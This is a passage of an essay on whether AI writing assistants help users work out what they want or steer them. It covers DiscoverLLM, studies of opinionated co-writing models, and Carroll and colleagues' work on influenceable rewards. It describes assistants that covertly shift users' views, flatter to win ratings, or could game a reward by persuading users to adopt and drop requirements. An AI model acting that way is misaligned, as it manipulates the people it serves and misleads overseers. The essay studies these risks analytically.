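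Some of the additional tests are reassuring. When a language model from another company played the user, the trained Llama was still 6% to 9% ahead of the best alternative. It also did better than CollabLLM on CollabLLM's own kind of simulated user, who has a complete goal from the start. So in that test, learning to help people who are unsure didn't make the model worse at helping people like the accountant.

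### Seventy-five people

The researchers then tested Qwen3 with 75 people recruited online. Each had to write a story, a poem or a personal essay on a topic chosen from a list, in a conversation of at least eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the untrained model, the untrained model with instructions to help users discover what they wanted, or the trained model.

Of the people who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction 7 or higher out of 10, compared with 78% for the untrained model and 72% for the one with instructions. The paper doesn't give the size of each group. Three equal groups would have had 25 people each. In groups of that size, 84% would be 21 people and 72% would be 18, but 78% would be 19.5, so the groups can't have been equal if the percentages are right.

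With about 25 people in each group, the difference between the trained and untrained models is one or two people. An approximate 95% interval for that difference runs from 16 points in favour of the untrained model to 28 points in favour of the trained one. The larger gap, between the trained model and the one with instructions, is about three people. The paper also reports that users of the trained model spent less time and were more satisfied with the finished writing, and that they were already more satisfied by the third turn. These results all favour the trained model, but the study is too small for the ratings to establish much.

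The comments show more clearly how the models differed. People said the untrained model carried out commands reliably but repeated itself and made only small changes. The version with instructions gave them ideas of their own, but some thought it wasted time before getting to work. Some users of the trained model were pleased that it "anticipated what I was thinking", while others found its options overwhelming. One complained that when asked to adjust an idea, the model removed it entirely.

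At least three situations could lead a person to say sincerely that a model had anticipated their thoughts. They may have had a definite wish and not mentioned it. They may have had a leaning that they noticed only when they saw the options. Or they may have liked what they read and assumed they had wanted it all along, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments explained choices they hadn't made.

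The study didn't check whether participants lacked a settled intent when they began. The researchers gave them no preparation and expected that many would start out unsure. Some may not have cared what the poem said, because they received £3 for about 15 minutes' work and nobody was going to read it aloud. Those participants would be happy with a model that quickly wrote a good poem, and their ratings wouldn't show whether the model had helped them form a view.

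### What the hidden tree rules out

*DiscoverLLM*'s main assumption is that users discover their intents. It acknowledges that real users may instead start with no direction and construct their intents during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over the result. It suggests that the simulation partly imitates this, because the simulated user seems to form a wish only when the assistant brings it up.

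The simulated user stops behaving like a real one when the assistant brings up something outside the tree. Suppose the tree contains "a cat" and the assistant writes a beautiful poem about a dog. A real user might decide that the dog is better, but the simulated user can only take it as a hint about cats. The conversation can reveal more or less of the tree but can't change it. An assistant trained on such users can't lead them astray, so it has no opportunity to learn to avoid doing so.

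A second assumption is that requirements never go away once the user has discovered them. To test it, the researchers looked for reversals in the 75 real conversations and found them in four, or 5.3%. One person asked for fantasy and later wanted the story grounded in reality, and another asked for free verse and then for rhyme. With so few cases, the true rate among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. People checked only the conversations that a language model had flagged as possible reversals, so the count misses any it overlooked. The count also misses users who dropped a requirement without saying so.

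People probably change their minds more in other situations than they do in fifteen minutes of work on a poem for strangers. The mourner may ask for a funny essay on Sunday and find on Tuesday that he can't bear it. The paper argues that allowing reversals would only make the task harder for every model. Reversals may lower every model's scores, but an assistant that has practised only on users who never change their minds has had no practice reopening a question that seemed settled.

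A third assumption is that users deal with one aspect of the work at a time. This seems harmless, since only 11 of the 75 conversations (14.7%) switched back and forth, mostly when someone briefly reminded the model of a limit such as a word count. The assumption that only the assistant's responses can change what the user wants matters more, because a call to his mother could do more than any draft to help the mourner work out what he wants his essay to say.

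### Two users who leave the same record

A user who wanted something all along and one who came to want it during the conversation can leave exactly the same record. Recording many real conversations and building simulated users that behave in the same way may therefore not produce a better model.

Suppose the woman with the unwritten toast repeatedly chooses between a plain draft and a teasing one, with new drafts each time. In one model she has a fixed leaning, a probability p of choosing the plain draft, and an observer considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. In the other she has no fixed leaning. She makes each choice by drawing a ball from an urn that starts with one plain ball and one teasing ball, then puts it back with another of the same kind. Each choice makes the same choice more likely next time. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn.

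The probability that she chooses the plain draft twice in a row is

fixed leaning: ∫₀¹ p² dp = 1/3

urn: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

The two models assign the same probability to every possible sequence of choices, of any length. In both, the proportion of plain drafts hardly changes after a few hundred choices, and she looks like someone with a stable taste. In the first model she had that taste from the start, while in the second the early draws produced it. No one could tell from a record of her choices, however long, which model is right, so a simulated user could match real transcripts perfectly and still misrepresent how her taste arose.

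An experiment can tell the two models apart. Suppose the assistant begins by showing her a plain toast, and reading it adds a ball to the urn just as choosing it would. Under the urn model, she then has a 2/3 chance of choosing the plain draft at her first real choice. If she has a fixed leaning, the chance is still 1/2. One woman's choice wouldn't be enough to show the difference, but a company could randomize the first draft for a few hundred users. Real people are surely less simple than either model, but the experiment would still show how much the first draft matters, an effect assumed to be zero when the simulated user has a hidden tree.

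### What a model of construction would need

Such a model first needs more than one possible final intent. A tree of requirements derived from a single finished text can't contain two incompatible completions, because that text satisfies every requirement in the tree. A developer could instead start with three finished toasts for the same sister, one plain, one teasing and one about their father, and make each toast's list of requirements more general until all three reach the same vague request. The simulated user would start from that request, and the drafts they read would affect which branch they took. Taking one branch would have to rule out parts of the others, whereas the branches in *DiscoverLLM* are independent.

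The model must also specify how strongly a draft shifts the user towards its own branch and how the user's intent changes between drafts. The experiment with randomized first drafts could be used to estimate the first. The second is harder to estimate because an assistant's records don't include what happens outside the conversation, such as a phone call or a night's sleep.

Users must also be able to drop requirements, which is a problem for a reward that counts new ones. If the assistant loses no points when the user drops a requirement, it can earn a point by persuading the user to want rhyme, talk them out of it, and then persuade them again for another point. Subtracting a point for every dropped requirement prevents this, but it also gives the assistant a reason to keep the woman from changing her mind, even when she has just realized that her teasing toast would hurt her sister.

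The target is the hardest part to replace. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the robot does well if it serves the true θ. Chan and colleagues measure regret against the best arm, and *DiscoverLLM* counts progress through a tree that contains the right answer. If the user could end up on any of three branches, a new requirement on one would earn as much reward as a new requirement on another. The length penalty would then decide between the branches, and the assistant would learn to lead the woman to whichever toast it could specify in the fewest words.

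## Whose intent it becomes, and how success could be judged

Suppose the woman ends the evening delighted with a teasing toast. Her delight shows that the toast meets the standard she has now, but the assistant helped form that standard, so her delight alone doesn't show that the assistant helped her.

Let p stand for everything the assistant asks and shows her, A_p for the acceptable set she ends up with, and y_p for her final toast. A satisfaction survey checks whether

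y_p ∈ A_p

A different process, q, might have left her with a different toast and a different set of acceptable toasts. Each toast could be acceptable only under the set its own process produced, in which case both processes would be judged fully successful.

For example, one assistant shows her two good plain toasts and a teasing one with stale jokes, and she decides that jokes don't belong at a wedding. Another shows her two sharp teasing toasts and a plain one full of clichés, and she decides that sincerity would sound false coming from her. In both cases she polishes her favourite and rates it 9 out of 10. The invented scores below show how each toast would rate by each standard.

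| | By the standard she formed with plain drafts | By the standard she formed with teasing drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Final plain toast | 9 | 4 |
| Final teasing toast | 3 | 9 |

Either way, she would be relieved not to have the other toast. Suppose the first assistant chose its drafts to fit what she had said about her sister, and the second favoured teasing toasts because they are shorter and cost less to produce. Both assistants score 9, though most people would say the first helped her and the second steered her.

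A low rating is still informative, because it means the toast failed even by the standard she formed during the process. A high rating can't show whether the model helped her work out what she wanted or steered her toward it, which also limits what the satisfaction ratings in the *DiscoverLLM* study can show.

### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

The example matters because assistants can shift what people think. In an early test, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the US to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side or the other.

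People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media was good for society, and an assistant that opposed it had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The shifts in the survey were small, at 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, but the task took only about six minutes.

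Haste explains part of the effect on the writing. People who finished in under 160 seconds moved furthest towards the assistant's side, but those who took four to six minutes also moved. Few people noticed the slant. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their earlier views only at the end, because stating a view beforehand might have committed them to it. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026 that addressed this. According to Folhapress' *Em teste, sugestões de IA em texto influenciam opinião de autores* (2026), it had 2,582 participants across two experiments, and the second recorded people's views before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for convicted criminals, genetically modified crops or fracking.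 Their views moved towards the assistant's side.

PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* puts the shift in users' views at nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and reports that it also occurred among people who accepted no suggestions. The suggestions had more effect than similar arguments in static text. The Transmitter adds that neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards made a difference.

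All these assistants argued for one side because researchers had told them to, but ordinary ones can lean too. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute asked several models to improve posts on contested topics while keeping their meaning. The models still changed the direction of the posts, and different models tended to push the same way, for instance towards gun control and against the death penalty, according to the institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*. The study measured the changes in the text but only simulated their effect on public opinion.

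An assistant may also leave people without a position. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. The mourner could end up with an essay that is neither funny nor sad, and stop there because it reads well.

The evidence doesn't show whether views about fracking are easier to change than wishes about a toast. The woman knows her sister far better than most people know the case for fracking, which should make her wishes harder to change. But Jakesch and colleagues mention the theory that people without firm attitudes infer them from their own behaviour. If the theory is right, someone who has just typed three jokes may conclude that she wanted a funny toast.

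### Forgetting whose idea it was

The woman might not even be able to tell her own ideas from the assistant's. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can make this distinction. In the study, 184 people thought of short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each. They used a chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen. For each one they remembered working on, they said whether the idea behind it was their own or came with AI support.

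| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Estimated chance of identifying the idea's source correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |
| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% |

There were only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. When people had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, they did worse than chance, claiming the idea as their own about 62% of the time. They also overestimated how well they had done.

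The test was hard in one respect, because people saw only the finished sentence and not the idea, and their own wording was a misleading clue to where the idea came from. But someone rereading their own finished essay has the same clue. If the mourner reads four openings from a model, takes the list of objects on the shelves from one and writes it up himself, he may sincerely remember the list as his. This is a drawback of the otherwise sensible practice of treating a model's drafts as candidates and then writing one's own version.

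A false memory doesn't make the wish suit him any less, but it makes his saying "this is what I had in mind" poor evidence of where the wish came from.

### Does choosing a draft make people like it more?

Even a perfectly balanced set of drafts might influence the woman, because she has to choose among them. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had women rate household appliances, choose one of two to keep, and rate the appliances again. Ratings of the chosen appliance tended to rise and those of the rejected one to fall. For decades psychologists took results like this as evidence that choosing changes what people like.

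In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Keith Chen and Jane Risen described a flaw in the method. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice gives extra information about what the person already liked. Suppose the woman's true liking is 7.5 for a plain toast and 6.5 for a teasing one, but she carelessly rates both a 7. She then chooses the plain toast because she likes it more, and her second ratings are accurate. The gap between her ratings has grown from zero to one point, although her preferences never changed. Chen and Risen also had some people choose only after both rounds of judgments. The same pattern appeared, and the choice can't have caused it because it hadn't happened yet.

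Later experiments removed the flaw by making sure the choice carried no information about people's existing preferences. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between two holiday destinations after telling them that the names would flash by too quickly to read. No names appeared, and the researchers told people afterwards which destination they had picked. People's ratings of that destination rose, but not when a computer had made the choice. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined the studies that had avoided the problem and still found a modest effect. Chen and Risen were right that the older experiments exaggerated the effect, but it does seem to exist.

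Asking a user to pick from several options therefore also slightly influences what the user prefers. After five rounds of picking teasing drafts, the woman may like them partly because she picked them.

### When the assistant can change what counts as success

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out what happens when a machine tries to satisfy preferences that it can also alter. In the paperclip game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human's preferences θ never change. Here θ can change at every step, with probabilities

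T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s is the situation, a is the assistant's action, and s′ and θ′ are the situation and preferences that follow. A developer who wants the assistant to maximize the person's total reward must now say which θ does the judging. Three answers suggest themselves, and each has a counterexample.

One way to judge success is to score each step by the preferences the person has at the time. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and would give the first video about one a score of −100. Watching it turns him into a believer, who gives each later video +100. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him three videos scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so by this standard the assistant should convert him.

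Judging by the person's final preferences makes this worse, because Bob's initial objection no longer counts. Under that objective, the assistant should convert him even if it has only one step. In another example, Alice asks for help eating healthily, and her assistant learns that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her diet does. She ends up content with fast food. Carroll and colleagues consider the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback similar to judging by final preferences, since people rate a response after reading it and a model can get a good rating by flattering them.

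The remaining answer is to go by the preferences the person started with. This seems safe, because the assistant gains nothing from changing them. But Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so by this standard the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would hate it and rate every day at −10. Similarly, if Bob had started as a believer, the assistant should keep him one, even if he later came to doubt the theories.

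Alice, Bob and Derek each begin with preferences that rank the options, but the woman's preferences don't yet rank a plain toast against a teasing one. The assistant can use her initial preferences to rule out toasts that would humiliate her sister, but they give it nothing to maximize when choosing among the rest.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. Their most careful proposal lets the assistant act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could end up with. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose the woman's unaided toast would score 5 by each of her three possible standards. The rule forbids the assistant from leading her to an excellent plain toast that scores 9, 4 and 4, because two of the scores are below 5. It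 allows a cautious compromise that scores 6, 6 and 5. In Bob's case, it allows only doing nothing.

They also point out that one can retell Bob's story with the same numbers so that the influence looks welcome. If the videos were string quartets and Bob were Gina, the student who was bored by classical music, many people would be glad that someone kept playing them to her. One therefore can't tell helping from steering by the numbers alone, without knowing what the change was and how it came about.

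### What would make the wish her own

Philosophers have tried to say when a wish that has changed is still the person's own. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, one that shifts to fit what is available without the person noticing. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to enjoy what one can have, and from learning through experience.

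An assistant can produce sour grapes by doing a task badly. If it writes feeble jokes, the woman may conclude that teasing is vulgar at weddings. If a friend then shows her a funny teasing toast and her objection disappears, it probably came from the weak jokes she had seen. If she laughs but still doesn't want teasing, she more likely learned something about what she wants.

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposed that whether a desire is autonomous depends on how it came about. It is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development when attending to that process, or wouldn't have resisted had they attended to it. Their reflection must also be unimpaired and free of self-deception. So if the woman learned that the assistant had shown her mostly teasing toasts because they were easy to produce, we should ask whether she would have objected to forming her wish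 that way.

The process that forms a user's intent may also shape how she judges that process. If a series of videos converted Bob to new beliefs, he would be grateful for the first one. Christman's condition that reflection not be impaired helps, because one can often recognize exhaustion, fear or missing information without knowing which wish is right. But Bob may be rested, calm and sincere, and still be reasoning from his new beliefs.

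In the research on biased writing assistants, people kept the views the assistant had moved them towards even after they were told about the bias. Perhaps they found the arguments convincing, in which case they had reason to keep their new views. Or perhaps being told about an influence isn't enough to undo it. So if a user still wants something after learning how a model influenced her, the wish may be her own, but the fact that she still wants it doesn't prove that.

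A wish can be the woman's own even if she didn't arrive at it alone. Every wish has outside causes, so if outside influence disqualified a wish, she would have none left. Her sense of humour came from growing up with her sister, and nobody thinks this makes it foreign to her. But influences differ in whether they give her a reason she can examine. A draft that reminds her how her sister laughed at their father's funeral gives her one, and she can reject it if she remembers the day differently. She has no such reason when she prefers a draft because it came first, or because the assistant never showed her the best alternative.

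Ownership in this sense comes in degrees. She can have good reasons for wanting the toast to be funny and still choose one joke over another because of the order in which she read them.

### What the tests can detect

None of these accounts can be applied by asking for a rating at the end, so judging an assistant requires other evidence. Several tests are practical, but each is incomplete.

The experiment with randomized first drafts gives a minimum for how many users' wishes depend on the order of the drafts. Suppose 62% of users who read a plain toast first end up wanting a plain one, compared with 40% of those who read a teasing one first. Then at least 22 in every 100 users would have wanted a different kind of toast if they had read the drafts in the other order.

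*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports such a comparison. People rated their view on whether sexual orientation is inborn or chosen, using an 11-point scale, before and after using search results biased towards one answer or the other. The two groups' averages started close together, at 1.54 and 1.27, but the search results pushed them apart, to 2.56 and 0.41.

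But an assistant that talks everyone into a plain toast, whatever the order, would show no difference. Detecting this requires a comparison group who work out their toasts without the assistant. If half of that group settle on plain toasts and 90% of the assistant's users do, the assistant is influencing people. It might be offering a good idea that few would have had alone, so this comparison measures influence but not whether it is welcome.

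Showing people the options they didn't see is the best check for sour grapes. If the woman abandons her teasing toast as soon as she reads one about the winter they nursed their father, her wish depended on a narrow selection. But the missing options are hard to find. *Aspirational Affordances of AI (2025)* argues that AI-generated text can make alternative ways of seeing social questions less salient and less plausible, and people rarely ask for what hasn't occurred to them. A second chatbot may not help much if it tends to suggest the same things as the first, so a friend or the woman's own old letters might be a better source. After an evening of polishing teasing toasts, she may also reject the new one partly because she has already chosen, so keeping her toast is weaker evidence than abandoning it would be.

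Asking again after a delay catches wishes that came from tiredness or relief, but it misses successful steering, because the effects last. Bob, for example, will still be a believer next week. A delay can even make a wish that came from the assistant seem more like the user's own, because by then she may have forgotten its source. It is better to ask her that same evening where the idea came from, and to ask a week later whether she still wants it.

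Asking a user for her reasons can expose a wish unconnected to anything else she cares about. If she can say only that the toast "flows well", she may just be admiring the prose. A fluent answer is weaker evidence that the wish is her own, because people readily explain choices they never made. If the assistant supplied arguments, she may also repeat them as her reasons. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, only about a third of the people who agreed with the assistant, and a fifth of those who disagreed, thought it had changed or inspired their argument. Asking what would change her mind, or comparing her reasons with notes she made before she saw any drafts, reveals more.

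Some researchers instead ask people whether the result feels like theirs. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote professional texts with and without AI suggestions. Their sense of ownership was about 0.85 to 1 point lower on a seven-point scale when they had suggestions. Matching the suggestions to each person's style restored about 0.43 points, and also led people to adopt about five percentage points more of the suggested text. Style matching therefore made people feel more ownership while increasing the model's share of the text, so the feeling is a poor guide to who shaped the result.

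Users can also feel in control without feeling as much ownership. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) had eight colleagues try a tool that asks multiple-choice questions and displays its assumptions before it makes an image, story or video. On average, the colleagues rated their sense of agency at 4.09 out of 5 but their ownership at only 3.22. One said that after choosing between options at every step, they no longer knew "if this was what I wanted in the first place". Eight people are too few to show how common this is, but such a remark deserves attention even when the person's other ratings are good, because a satisfaction score would not reveal it.

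A record of who proposed each idea makes up for bad memory. Ram and colleagues found that interactive AI systems rarely keep one. Their category of "co-authored" intent describes who settled the system's version of the intent, not how the user came to have the wish. In *Who Shaped What?*, Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026) built an image editor that keeps such a record and had 20 people use it. The record reminded them of steps they had forgotten, but it didn't always change whom they credited.

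The same sequence of suggestions and corrections could come from someone pushing the AI towards an idea they already had, or from someone exploring a direction the AI had suggested. Earlier suggestions also influenced edits that people later started themselves. If the accountant accepts the assistant's joke about the flood, the humor appears in the record as the assistant's idea, although he wanted a funny essay from the beginning. The mourner's request to "make it funnier" appears as his own idea, although he typed it after reading three comic openings.

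A record is more useful if it starts before the first draft. The woman could spend five minutes writing down what she wants her sister to feel and what she is unsure about. The record could then list every draft she saw, in order, with her reaction to each. If "funny" first appears right after a funny draft, she knows which alternative to read before she commits, though the timing doesn't prove that the draft gave her the idea.

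A developer can combine several of these tests. Suppose two assistants each satisfy 84% of their users. With the first, the order of the drafts shifts the final wish by 5 percentage points, and 10% of users change their minds when they see options it left out. With the second, the figures are 30 points and 35%. The second looks more like it is steering its users, but only if the two groups of users were alike to begin with. People like the accountant, who arrived with a standard, will pass every test with either assistant. If the first assistant happened to serve more of them, its better results would show only that its users were harder to steer.
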